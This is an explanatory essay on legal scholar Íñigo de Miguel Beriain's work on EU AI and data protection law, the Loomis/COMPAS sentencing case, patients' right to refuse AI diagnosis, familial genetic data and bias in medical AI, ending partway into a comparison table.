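# Íñigo de Miguel Beriain on AI regulation, data protection and legal personhood

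## De Miguel's background and work on EU research guidance

Íñigo de Miguel Beriain is a legal scholar and philosopher at the University of the Basque Country who writes about how the law should treat AI, medical data and genetic technology. De Miguel came to AI from biolaw, the law governing medicine, genetics and biomedical research, and still tends to reason about software by comparison with drugs, patients and clinical trials.

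De Miguel holds three doctorates. He received the first, in law, from UNED, Spain's national distance university, in 2003, with a thesis on the embryo and biotechnology. The second, in philosophy, concerns human dignity beyond anthropocentrism, the view that puts human beings at the centre of all value. The third, in biomedical research (2021), examines the ethical and social impact of new technologies on medical practice. The University of the Basque Country's *Iñigo de Miguel Beriain* dates the philosophy doctorate to 2014, while Ikerbasque's *Iñigo de Miguel Beriain* dates it to 2017. The earlier date is probably right, because the university awarded the degree and records the thesis title and both supervisors along with the year.

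De Miguel is a research professor in the university's Chair in Law and the Human Genome group, employed by Ikerbasque, the Basque foundation for science. According to UIK's course programme *¿Son necesarios nuevos neuroderechos?* (2025), De Miguel also has a degree in economics and business, sits on the Spanish Bioethics Committee and chairs the Basque committee that reviews the ethics of drug research.

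De Miguel moved gradually from genetics to AI. Both subjects appear in the publication list for *Participatory Approaches to a New Ethical and Legal Framework for ICT* in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. In 2020 De Miguel published a criticism of the Geneva Statement on heritable genome editing and a response to Felicity Boardman on gene editing and disabled people. That year De Miguel also published articles on whether patients may refuse diagnosis by AI, on AI in Spanish criminal procedure (with Miren Josune Pérez Estrada), and on machine learning in health care (with Begoña Sanz and Guillermo Lazcoz). Many of the titles are replies to other people's work. In *European controls to mitigate bias in AI healthcare systems are inadequate* (2025), De Miguel told the University of the Basque Country that "we cannot scrap AI nor should it be scrapped", and that the job is to reduce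 harms nobody can eliminate.

### The GDPR and the AI Act

Two EU laws provide the legal framework for most of this work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to process such data is the "controller", who needs one of six legal bases for each use: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or the controller's own legitimate interests, unless the person's rights outweigh them.

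The GDPR also prohibits the use of special category data, which include health and genetic data, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research under a law with suitable safeguards. A developer can end up holding such data without asking for them. De Miguel Beriain, Schaber and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, illustrate this with a 2013 study in which Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel analysed the Facebook "likes" of more than 58,000 volunteers. Their model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. A project that infers sexual orientation in this way has the same legal duties as one that asks people directly.

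Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are solely automated, meaning taken without meaningful human involvement. Such decisions are allowed only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. For special category data, the only exceptions are explicit consent and a law serving a substantial public interest. A medical decision falls outside Article 22 if a doctor studies the system's output and can overrule it, but probably not if the doctor signs whatever appears on the screen. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues therefore want controllers to give human reviewers training, authority and incentives to override the system.

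The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages.

| Tier | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | Nobody may sell or use the system in the EU |
| High-risk | Many medical devices; tools that help judges interpret facts and law | Strict requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy |
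| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must learn that they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost no specific duties |

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those used in chatbots. The AI Act and the GDPR overlap, so a diagnostic tool trained on hospital records will usually have to satisfy both. Its classification under the AI Act does not provide a legal basis for processing personal data under the GDPR.

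### PANELFIT

De Miguel's largest piece of practical work on these questions was PANELFIT, a project on data protection and ethics in information and communication technology (ICT) that ran from 1 November 2018 to 30 April 2022, before the AI Act became law. The EU funded it under its Horizon 2020 research programme (grant 788039). Its name abbreviates "Participatory Approaches to a New Ethical and Legal Framework for ICT". The premise was that the rules on ICT research were changing faster than small companies and research groups could follow, and that someone should write an open handbook for them. An outline of the project, PANELFIT (2021), lists its three subjects as the commercialisation of data, informed consent, and security.

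According to CORDIS, the coordinator was based in Leioa, where the University of the Basque Country has its main campus, and the project had fourteen other participants, two of which left early. The participants included the Austrian Academy of Sciences, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the Danish Board of Technology and the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. Besides the guidelines, the partners produced a critical analysis of EU data protection law, a handbook for journalists, an information pack for citizens and a code of conduct for researchers.

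UIK credits De Miguel with writing the proposal that won the grant and serving on the coordination team. De Miguel also commented on drafts of the code of conduct (Prakash 2022, *Code of Conduct for Responsible Research and Innovation*) and reviewed the chapter on obtaining datasets in a companion volume, PANELFIT's *The GDPR*. In the AI volume, De Miguel wrote all but two sections of the first part, all of the second part, and the first worked scenario.

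Consortium members drafted the guidelines, more than 25 reviewers commented in two rounds, and an outside expert then validated the text. The plan in CORDIS had instead called for validation by two data protection agencies. PANELFIT describes the expert's validation as a personal opinion, and warns readers that the guidelines are not legal advice and that the AI Act was still a draft when they were written.

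### The AI guidelines, stage by stage

The first part of the AI volume matches GDPR provisions to the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group published in 2019. De Miguel based the second part, which a developer would work from, on CRISP-DM, a standard six-stage description of data projects. He then applied it to an imagined tool that reads chest X-rays for COVID-19 when a radiologist cannot keep up because colleagues are off sick.

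In the first stage, "business understanding", the developer decides what the tool is for. The X-ray reader could support a radiologist, help a family doctor decide whether to refer a patient, carry out a first triage, or replace the doctor altogether. De Miguel classes the last two uses as automated decision-making, which is subject to much stricter rules and may be illegal in many countries. The developer also sets acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives before collecting any data, because a small gain in accuracy sometimes requires many more personal records. If a transparent model performs as well as an opaque one, the developer should choose the transparent one. Because this tool uses health data on a large scale, the developer must also appoint a data protection officer and carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to people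 made before processing starts.

At the next stage, "data understanding", De Miguel recommends using no personal data if the job allows it; failing that, no special category data; and failing that, as little as possible. The X-ray team would start with the images alone and add age, sex or earlier illnesses only if the gain in accuracy justified it. His example of what to avoid is the Norwegian Tax Administration, which tested 500 variables for a tool that finds errors in tax returns and kept 30. He suggests that better selection at the outset would have avoided much of the collection. This criticism is a little unfair, because nobody can be sure which 30 variables matter before testing a longer list. De Miguel partly concedes this in the X-ray case, where the team may not know whether the extra data are worth having until the training phase. His advice to watch the learning curve is more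 practical. Developers would train on a small set, track accuracy as the set grows, and collect more data only when it seems necessary.

Developers also choose a legal basis at this stage. Those who work with patients usually rely on consent, but De Miguel recommends avoiding it when collecting new data from people in urgent need of care, because they are hardly in a position to refuse. The European Data Protection Board, the body of national data protection authorities, had made the same argument about clinical trials. De Miguel extends it to other unequal relationships but warns that the local ethics committee may disagree. Consent also makes merged datasets harder to manage, because if people in one of the original datasets withdraw, the team has to find and delete their data in the merged set.

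"Data preparation" means correcting errors and looking for bias, which is systematic error that makes a system work worse for some groups or treat them unfairly. De Miguel cites the Google Photos software, which labelled some black people as gorillas in 2015, and attributes the error to training photographs that showed mostly white people. If the X-rays come mainly from white patients over forty, the developer must declare this and warn that the tool may work less well for other patients.

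During "modelling", the training stage, the developer removes any data that turns out to be unnecessary for the model. De Miguel lists techniques for this, including federated learning, which trains a model without gathering the data in one place. People keep their rights to see, correct and erase their data when it is in a training set, though research exemptions can narrow those rights. After erasing a record, the developer must destroy the model only if it contains the record or someone could infer the record from it.

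"Evaluation" must take place in conditions like those of real use, so a tool meant for Italy needs validation on Italian patients or a similar population. De Miguel recommends an independent audit for a system this risky, but he doubts that an auditor can understand much of the inner workings of a machine-learning model and would prefer the audit to examine the safeguards around it. At "deployment", the developer checks whether the finished model still holds personal data, as some types do by design, and gives users the model's accuracy figures, with a clear warning when a result is too poor to be useful.

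Some of the article numbers in the text are wrong, so anyone working from it will need to check them against the regulation. For example, De Miguel cites Article 11(3) of the GDPR for the two extra months allowed for answering a difficult request, but that rule is in Article 12(3).

### Ethics by Design

De Miguel also has a slight connection to a better-known document, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), which the European Commission requested for applicants to Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020. Brandt Dainow and Philip Brey wrote the text, and the method is theirs. The acknowledgements name De Miguel as one of five outside reviewers, alongside Commission staff. What look like two reviewers' comments were left in the published version by accident, one of them a request for requirements on data trusts, but they are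 unsigned, and nothing in the document shows what De Miguel asked for or changed.

The method grew partly out of SHERPA, an earlier EU project on the ethics of AI. According to SHERPA's *Ethics by Design*, researchers have little awareness of ethics and little guidance, and the funder risks paying for harmful systems. Dainow and Brey therefore treat ethics as a set of system requirements, on a par with reliability or security. They begin with six principles: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability. They derive requirements from each principle, and tasks from the requirements. Developers fit the tasks into the development method their team already uses and carry them out with specific tools. The tasks fall into six phases, from setting objectives to final testing.

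For example, the principle of transparency yields a requirement that users must know when they are dealing with a machine. At the high-level design phase, designers must therefore make sure nobody could mistake any part of the system for a human, bearing in mind that some people do not know what "chatbot" means. The weight of a requirement varies with the stakes. A system that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision in readable form, while one that manages appointments needs less. If a system's aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles, the project should stop.

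Dainow and Brey hold that obeying the law is not enough for ethical compliance, partly because legal duties are limited in scope. The GDPR, for example, applies to personal data, but a system can produce racial bias from non-personal data. They also rule out designs that deliberately foster attachment or addiction, and ask developers to consider environmental impact along the supply chain. The law may later cover some of these issues, and they expect ethics to anticipate it. Their document is not official EU guidance and creates no new obligations, so its capitalised "MUST" has no legal force. However, EU Grants' *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) does require every AI system in a funded project to comply with the values of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, though applicants may use a method other than Dainow and Brey's to meet this requirement.

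Critics object that non-binding guidance easily becomes a form to fill in, and that a completed form can make a bad project look respectable. Johann Čas, who wrote the second scenario in de Miguel Beriain and colleagues, on AI for predicting crime, raises a version of this worry from inside PANELFIT. He warns that ethics procedures may lend security research legitimacy "without guaranteeing ethical and legal compliance in practice". He had meant to base the scenario on a real EU project but gave up because most of the relevant documents were classified. De Miguel's own checklists are open to the same criticism, because several items cover only whether the controllers "have considered" an impact assessment, an audit or a data protection officer. A team can truthfully tick those items without having put any of these measures in place. The PANELFIT partners were evidently aware of such concerns,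 since they included the question "Too many guidelines and too little guidance?" in the title of their March 2022 event in Vienna.

A checklist's strength depends on what backs it, and the GDPR backs much of De Miguel's. A team that merely "considers" an impact assessment for the X-ray tool has therefore broken the law, whatever it ticked. A list can change what engineers build if they receive it at the design stage, because logs, explanations and ways for humans to intervene are hard to add once a system is finished. Dainow and Brey also recommend an ethicist's risk assessment and consultation with the people a system will affect, partly to catch problems that no standard list contains.

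That is a good answer where a regulator or a funder can demand the evidence. It is much weaker for requirements that go beyond the law, such as those on attachment or the environment, because a team that ignores them faces few consequences outside a funder's ethics review. The AI Act has since made much of the voluntary list binding for high-risk systems, including human oversight, record-keeping and data quality. But it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and researchers were the main audience for both sets of guidance.

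## Individual rights against algorithms in court and in medicine

In July 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges may consider a secret algorithm's prediction when sentencing a defendant. De Miguel thinks the court was wrong. His objection concerns what people can demand when an algorithm contributes to a decision about them, a question he later examined for patients.

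### The Loomis case

Bradley (2016) set out the facts for the majority in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea deal, prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the judge could still take them into account. The judge ordered a background report, which came with an assessment by COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help prison and probation staff. COMPAS uses criminal records and an interview to score three risks from one to ten: reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Loomis scored as high risk on all three.

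The report warned against using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge then ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized", and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had breached his right to due process.

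Loomis complained mainly that Northpointe treats the workings of COMPAS as a trade secret, so he could not find out how it had weighed the facts about him or check whether the result was accurate. Bradley replied that Loomis had seen everything the judge had seen. The assessment listed 21 questions and answers, including that he had been arrested 12 times before, and he could have corrected any of them or argued that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

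Loomis also argued that COMPAS describes groups, while a sentence has to fit an individual. Northpointe acknowledges in its own guide that the tool does not predict what a particular person will do. For example, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. Bradley accepted that a score could not be the deciding factor, but thought that more information would help judges individualise a sentence.

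Loomis's remaining objection was to COMPAS's use of gender. Men reoffend more often than women on average, and COMPAS accounts for this, but the two sides disagreed about how, because Northpointe would not disclose the method. Bradley held that including gender makes the scores more accurate for both sexes, and that Loomis had not proved the sentencing judge relied on gender. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, under which a generalisation about men can be unlawful even if the statistics support it.

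The court upheld the sentence without dissent but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the scores cannot settle whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report with COMPAS scores has to include these limits and five warnings:

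- Northpointe has refused to disclose how COMPAS weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority defendants as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change.
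- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warning about minorities refers partly to an analysis of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica. It found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe disputed this, and according to *Reprogramming Fairness*, both were right under different definitions of fairness. The invented numbers below show how both can be right.

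| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

People rated high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, which is the kind of fairness Northpointe defended. But among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in the other group. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise all these figures, so whoever builds it has to choose which ones to equalise.

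### De Miguel's critique

In *Does the use of risk assessments in sentences respect the right to due process?* (2018), published in *Law, Probability and Risk*, De Miguel criticized the ruling. As he reads it, the court excused the lack of an adequate explanation on the grounds that the tool was accurate enough and that judges could understand how it might go wrong. He argues that this reasoning contains contradictions and misunderstandings, and that the justice system should use open-source algorithms, at least for sentencing.

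Much in the opinion supports him. Bradley wrote that the court was not in a position to assess the mixed research on the tool's accuracy. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its inmates, while a 2010 study for the same department found the tool reliable overall but its violence score below the usual standard. On judges' understanding, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers. The court had also refused, without explanation, a brief from Northpointe about the tool.

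The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison, but Bradley lists "diverting low-risk prison-bound offenders" to an alternative among the permitted uses. These look like the same decision. The ruling on gender is even harder to defend, because Loomis had to prove that the judge relied on gender although he could not find out how gender affected the scores.

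The court does have a reasonable defence. Judges without a COMPAS score still predict who will reoffend, often by intuition, which nobody can validate on thousands of past cases. The trial judge also said that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and Loomis did not argue that the other reasons were too weak to support it, so the scores may not have harmed him. The first point supports using tested tools, but those tools don't have to be secret. A judge has to explain a sentence so that a higher court can review it, and a score with hidden workings gives the higher court very little to review.

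De Miguel returned to the case with Pérez Estrada, a specialist in procedural law. In *La inteligencia artificial en el proceso penal español* (2019), they write of their "indignation" at the ruling, and their account of it is unfair. They claim that the court endorsed COMPAS as sufficient proof for decisions about imprisonment, which is close to the opposite of what Bradley held. They also quote the trial judge's remarks to Loomis as if the Supreme Court had made them.

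Their argument about Spanish law is more careful. They want each algorithm independently validated before a criminal court uses it, but they suggest requiring only that it improve on the alternatives, not that it be perfect. They ask why a court should accept human judgments about lying but refuse an algorithm's, when people detect lies about half the time, little better than chance, and some algorithms seem to manage 70%.

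De Miguel and Pérez Estrada, however, consider reliability necessary but not sufficient. The Spanish constitution establishes a right to a trial "with all the guarantees", and they see three ways an algorithm could infringe it. First, the judge could absorb a tool's bias or, if the tool is very reliable, be led to adopt its results. Second, the two sides are no longer equal if only the prosecution can use the tool. Third, a defendant who doesn't understand how the tool reached its result can't contest it in practice, despite having a formal right to do so.

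The worry that reliable tools will sway judges would also count against DNA evidence, which rightly sways them. The point about the defence is much stronger and applies directly to Loomis. De Miguel and Pérez Estrada add that some of their objections carry less weight for decisions about people already serving a sentence, which are the kind Northpointe designed COMPAS for.

### Would open source have helped?

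Publishing the code would have ended Northpointe's secrecy, but a published model can still be impossible to understand. De Miguel and Pérez Estrada point out that even programmers have trouble understanding what a complex algorithm does. If COMPAS were a large neural network, Loomis could have read all the code without learning how it produced his score.

Predicting reoffending may not require a complicated model. Abrahamson cites a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which a model with four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. A defendant could check a model like that with a calculator. *Pursuing Open-Source Development of Predictive Algorithms* (2020) supports De Miguel's conclusion on other grounds, namely that transparency and collaboration should make sentencing tools more accurate and that open development costs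 less.

A court could instead ask an independent auditor to inspect the code in confidence. This would protect the company's investment and might reveal a badly built tool. But an audit shows how well a tool works in general, whereas Loomis wanted to know whether it had gone wrong in his case. I think De Miguel is right to ask for open-source code in sentencing, as long as the model is also simple enough for the defence to use.

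### European law since Loomis

The question matters beyond Wisconsin, since Lu (2025) cites a count of more than 60 US jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools before trial. The Hague District Court took a stricter view of secrecy in February 2020. It held that SyRI, a Dutch government tool for finding possible fraud against the state, violated the right to privacy because its operation was hidden.

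EU law now gives defendants more protection than Loomis had, though less than De Miguel asked for. In 2023, De Miguel and Guillermo Lazcoz examined how the draft AI Act would affect criminal law. The final Act bans tools that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It classes as high-risk other tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, and tools that help judges apply the law. Someone whose legal position suffers because of such a tool can ask for a clear explanation of its role and of the main elements of the decision, but developers don't have to publish their code.

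The GDPR is little help here because it doesn't cover the work of police and criminal courts in prosecuting and punishing crime. A separate 2016 directive restricts solely automated decisions in that field, but it wouldn't have helped Loomis either, because a human judge sentenced him. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* therefore proposes adapting the rights of the defence at EU level, building them into the design of the tools and leaving enforcement to national authorities. Afroze (2026) finds that risk scores, facial recognition matches and software for interpreting DNA still routinely escape the scrutiny the law requires for other expert evidence.

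De Miguel later gives human experts a larger role. In a 2024 chapter on forensic science, he and L. I. A. de Miguel argue that AI should never replace them, because a court must be able to question someone about how an examination reached its conclusion. If nobody can answer, in their view, using the tool violates the right to a defence. They again use human performance as the benchmark for bias, and say a level similar to that of ordinary forensic work may be acceptable unless there is a good reason to demand more of machines. However, an expert who knows a tool's error rate but not how it reached a particular result would leave a defendant in roughly the same position as Loomis.

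### The right to refuse AI in medicine

A defendant cannot refuse a sentence the way a patient can refuse treatment, so De Miguel's remedy in court is a tool that the defence can examine. In 2019, the medical ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued on three grounds that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning.

Ploug and Holm argue that patients may not want to lose the doctor's help in working out what they value and acting on it, and that AI systems can be biased and opaque. They also think patients can have rational concerns about what AI in health care will do to society. They evidently had a wide range of concerns in mind, since they cite both Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence and research on doctors losing their skills.

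De Miguel replied in 2020 that he accepted the right but not necessarily the argument for it. If the right depends on a patient's rational interests, someone has to decide which interests are rational, and he finds this implausible unless we are willing to judge each patient's ideology or religion. Doctors don't assess the theology of a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. He therefore bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism, meaning that people with very different beliefs have to be able to use the same health service.

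This makes the right simpler to use, because patients don't have to give a reason. But it also makes it harder to justify why others should pay for it, since someone who refuses AI is usually asking for a human to do the work instead, whereas someone who refuses a transfusion is only asking doctors not to give it. Ploug and Holm can argue that the patient who refuses AI has a good reason and deserves help, but De Miguel can only point to the patient's preference, and health services turn down many preferences.

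He would limit the right to refuse in at least three circumstances: when honouring a refusal would require doctors to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, when it would cost too much, and when it would deprive other patients of adequate care.

De Miguel, Begoña Sanz and Guillermo Lazcoz argued in 2020 that the GDPR's right against solely automated decisions is adequate but not sufficient for machine learning in medicine. They called for more regulation and for a new profession of "Health Information Counsellors".

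Ploug and Holm have since argued that patients should also have a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, which an independent AI system could provide. They present this as part of a case for regulating AI through rights rather than through levels of risk, the AI Act's main approach. A regulator may have approved a system because it is safe enough overall, but that gives a patient no way to challenge a doubtful diagnosis. A second AI opinion would also be cheap, so De Miguel's limits on cost and access would rarely apply, but it would not help a patient who objects to AI as such.

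### An illustration: breast screening

In a hypothetical example that is not De Miguel's, a woman goes for breast screening and asks, without giving a reason, that no AI read her mammogram.

There is unusually good evidence on what her choice would mean. Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and one or two radiologists then read it with the software's help. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant. In the interim results, AI had reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

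To test the limit on harm, suppose that seven in every thousand women screened have a cancer. The gap of 6.7 percentage points would then mean about one extra missed cancer for every 2,100 women who refuse AI. That harm is real, and a doctor should tell a woman about it if she wants to refuse. But reading by two radiologists is far from futile, and she could refuse screening altogether, which would be much worse for her. The limit on harm therefore doesn't justify overriding her refusal. It might if radiologists without AI missed most cancers and the software found nearly all of them.

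Her refusal also takes little extra time. Without the software, two radiologists each read her mammogram. With it, a 44% reduction brings the average down to 1.12 readings, so her refusal adds about 0.9 of a reading, or roughly a minute if a radiologist reads fifty mammograms an hour. The clinic would also need some way to keep her images out of the software, which could take more work than the extra reading.

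Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu, whose work De Miguel cites, have proposed a stricter test, under which public health services should offer a reasonable but second-best treatment if it costs no more than the best one. Under that test, she could perhaps have one radiologist read her mammogram but not two. A single reading would save money but probably miss more cancers, so a clinic that is strict about cost would make her choice more dangerous.

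Other patients' access to care is the most serious problem, because it depends on how many women refuse. Suppose a clinic screens 100,000 women a year and has cut its staff to match the lower workload. If 10% of the women refuse AI, the radiologists have 8,800 extra readings, an increase of about 8%, and other women may wait longer for their results. De Miguel's limit would then allow the clinic to turn down some refusals. But the clinic caused part of the shortage by cutting its staff, and a health service shouldn't be able to remove a right by planning as if nobody would use it. I would count only shortages that the clinic could not reasonably have avoided. Even then, if it could accommodate only some of the women, it would have to choose between them, and it might end up asking for their reasons, which De Miguel wanted to keep out of the decision.

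Better average accuracy is a weak reason to override her, because she bears nearly all of the added risk and adults are allowed to take much larger risks with their own health. It would be a stronger reason if the algorithm were checking a chest X-ray for tuberculosis, since a patient whose case is missed can infect other people. Better average accuracy would not have answered Loomis's complaint that he could not find out whether the algorithm was wrong about him. Cost is a better reason to refuse a patient, because other people pay it, but a hospital would need to decide what cost is "too high". It could start with what it already spends on comparable requests, such as a woman's request for a female doctor.

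## Data protection, bias and the EU AI Act

De Miguel's joint work on EU law deals largely with problems that individual rights don't solve well. For example, if mammogram software misses more cancers in some groups than in others, a woman who insists that humans read her mammogram protects herself but not other patients.

### Machine learning under the GDPR

In *Machine learning in the EU health care context* (2020), De Miguel, Sanz and Lazcoz describe a new "physician-computer-patient relationship" in which patients could lose much of their right to informed consent and a system could discriminate against them because of their personal circumstances. In their view, the traditional principles of medical law cannot meet this challenge.

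Using a model to rank treatments weakens consent, because patients normally rely on the doctor's reasons for recommending a treatment, and the doctor may have little to offer beyond the ranking. De Miguel Beriain and his co-authors consider the GDPR's right against solely automated decisions insufficient on its own. It rarely helps here, since it no longer applies once a doctor has properly reviewed the output.

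Discrimination is even harder for an individual to contest. If a tool misses 5% of tumours in one group of patients and 15% in another, nobody could tell from a single result that tumours in the second group are three times as likely to be missed, even if every patient had an attentive doctor with the power to overrule the tool. The Health Information Counsellors whom De Miguel, Sanz and Lazcoz propose could explain a result to a patient, but they would need error rates for each group to warn the patient about this difference.

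Their article said that nobody had yet demonstrated the promised benefits in clinical practice, but the Swedish breast-screening trial has since demonstrated them for one use.

### Genetic data and the family

The GDPR gives its rights to the "data subject", the identifiable person whom the data describe. A genetic test describes the person who gave the sample and, less exactly, that person's relatives. In *Your genetic data is my genetic data*, Kuru and de Miguel Beriain (2022) considered whether biological relatives are also data subjects and concluded that they can be. They explored the conflicts this could cause over the rights to information, access, erasure and restriction of processing, which freezes the data during a dispute.

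Ana and Jon are hypothetical siblings. A consumer DNA test shows that Ana has a variant of the BRCA1 gene that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She posts the result online under her name and lets the company keep her data for research. Ana almost certainly inherited the variant from a parent, so Jon has about a one-in-two chance of carrying it too. He wants the post taken down and the data erased.

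If Jon is a data subject, all four rights create problems. The company may have to tell him that it holds data about him, which could reveal a risk he never wanted to know about. If it gives him access, he sees Ana's results. If it erases the data at his request, Ana loses them too. If it freezes the data, she cannot use them until the dispute ends.

De Miguel and Daniel Jove proposed a way to resolve such disputes in *Is it possible to place limits on the self-determination...* (2021). Under their proposal, the company first examines its legal basis for the processing, then weighs the purpose, the context and the harm to each person. If the relatives still disagree, a data protection authority or a court decides. De Miguel and Jove think that someone in Jon's position would usually succeed in opposing publication, because the post exposes special category data about him without his agreement.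 The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so Ana can tell the family over dinner, but the EU's Court of Justice has refused to extend that exemption to a web page open to anyone.

De Miguel and Jove think a nephew who asks a testing company for the part of his aunt's results that concerns him would probably be refused access, because her privacy would prevail unless he had a better reason than curiosity. Research use is less clear. Doctors and biomedical researchers bound by professional secrecy would not have to inform Jon, but a company that used the data for other purposes would.

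One objection is that the GDPR defines genetic data as coming "in particular" from a sample of the person concerned. De Miguel Beriain and Jove answer that "in particular" does not mean "only", and that it would be absurd if a test on one identical twin revealed nothing personal about the other. Another objection is that nobody knows whether Jon has the variant until he takes a test. They reply that information need not be true to be personal data. An insurer that uses a father's test to make decisions about his children is processing data about the children, even if he turns out not to be their biological father.

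Both replies are convincing. Their answer to the objection that all humans are related, so that everyone's genome would become everyone's data, is weaker. They say that distant relatives share less DNA and therefore have less at stake, which is true but doesn't give companies a cutoff. When processing rests on the donor's consent, they suggest informing relatives up to the third or fourth degree and say this does not seem a disproportionate effort. That is hard to accept, because the company doesn't know who Ana's cousins are and would have to collect a family tree to find out. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, controllers need not gather extra data solely to identify people for compliance.

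Kuru and de Miguel Beriain ask the European Data Protection Board to revisit a 2004 working document on genetic data and develop principles for these conflicts. *Familial genomic data and the GDPR* (2021), a briefing from the international genomics alliance GA4GH, also found the law uncertain. In Ana and Jon's case, a sensible principle might require the public post to be removed but let researchers keep the data under a code instead of Ana's name.

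### How bias spreads

Bias can be invisible in any one person's data. In *Is more data always better?*, Lazcoz and de Miguel (2025) describe bias as spreading throughout a system's life. De Miguel gives the example of a system trained mostly on people with very fair skin, which then works badly on darker skin. A tool that checks photographs of moles for melanoma could have this problem.

Bias can enter when developers choose what to predict, even before they collect any data. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program did not use race, and it predicted future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because hospitals had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

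Testing can then hide the problem. Suppose the mole tool detects 90% of melanomas on fair skin and 70% on dark skin, and the test set contains 190 melanomas on fair skin and 10 on dark skin. The tool will detect about 178 of the 200, or 89%. If the developer reports only that figure, the tool will seem to work almost equally well for everyone.

More can go wrong once clinics use the tool. A clinic may buy a different camera, or its doctors may stop looking carefully at moles the tool has cleared. If the clinic's records later help to train a new version, a melanoma that everyone missed will be labelled as a healthy mole, and the new version will learn to make the same mistake.

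EU medical device law mostly regulates products before they go on sale. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must generally first satisfy a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products. Lazcoz and de Miguel argue that this may be inadequate for a problem that is social as well as technical. De Miguel told the University of the Basque Country that many of the methods predate AI and that the rules suit traditional biomedical research, where everything is relatively stable.

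This criticism is somewhat unfair to the device rules, which date from 2017 and require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. Many medical AI products also stay fixed between updates, though the conditions in which they are used change. But monitoring works best for failures that someone notices, and a single missed melanoma looks like bad luck rather than a fault in the product. Niemiec, Davis and Hauglid (2026), in *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias in medical AI?*, note that device law covers bias only implicitly, through its general requirements on safety and performance.

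Stability may not be the main issue, because regulators can evidently overlook bias in a stable product too if nobody has to report results by group. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a clip on the finger, have been used for decades and contain essentially no AI. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in black patients as in white patients.

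### Using sensitive data against bias

To find out whether a tool works worse for some group, a developer usually has to know who belongs to that group, which often means processing special category data. The AI Act and the European Health Data Space (EHDS), an EU regulation on access to electronic health data, each provide a way to do this. Lazcoz and De Miguel analysed Article 10(5) of the AI Act and the proposed EHDS. Legislators have since replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a, which keeps the same six conditions, and added an opt-out right to the EHDS.

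| | AI Act, Article 4a | EHDS |
|---|---|---|
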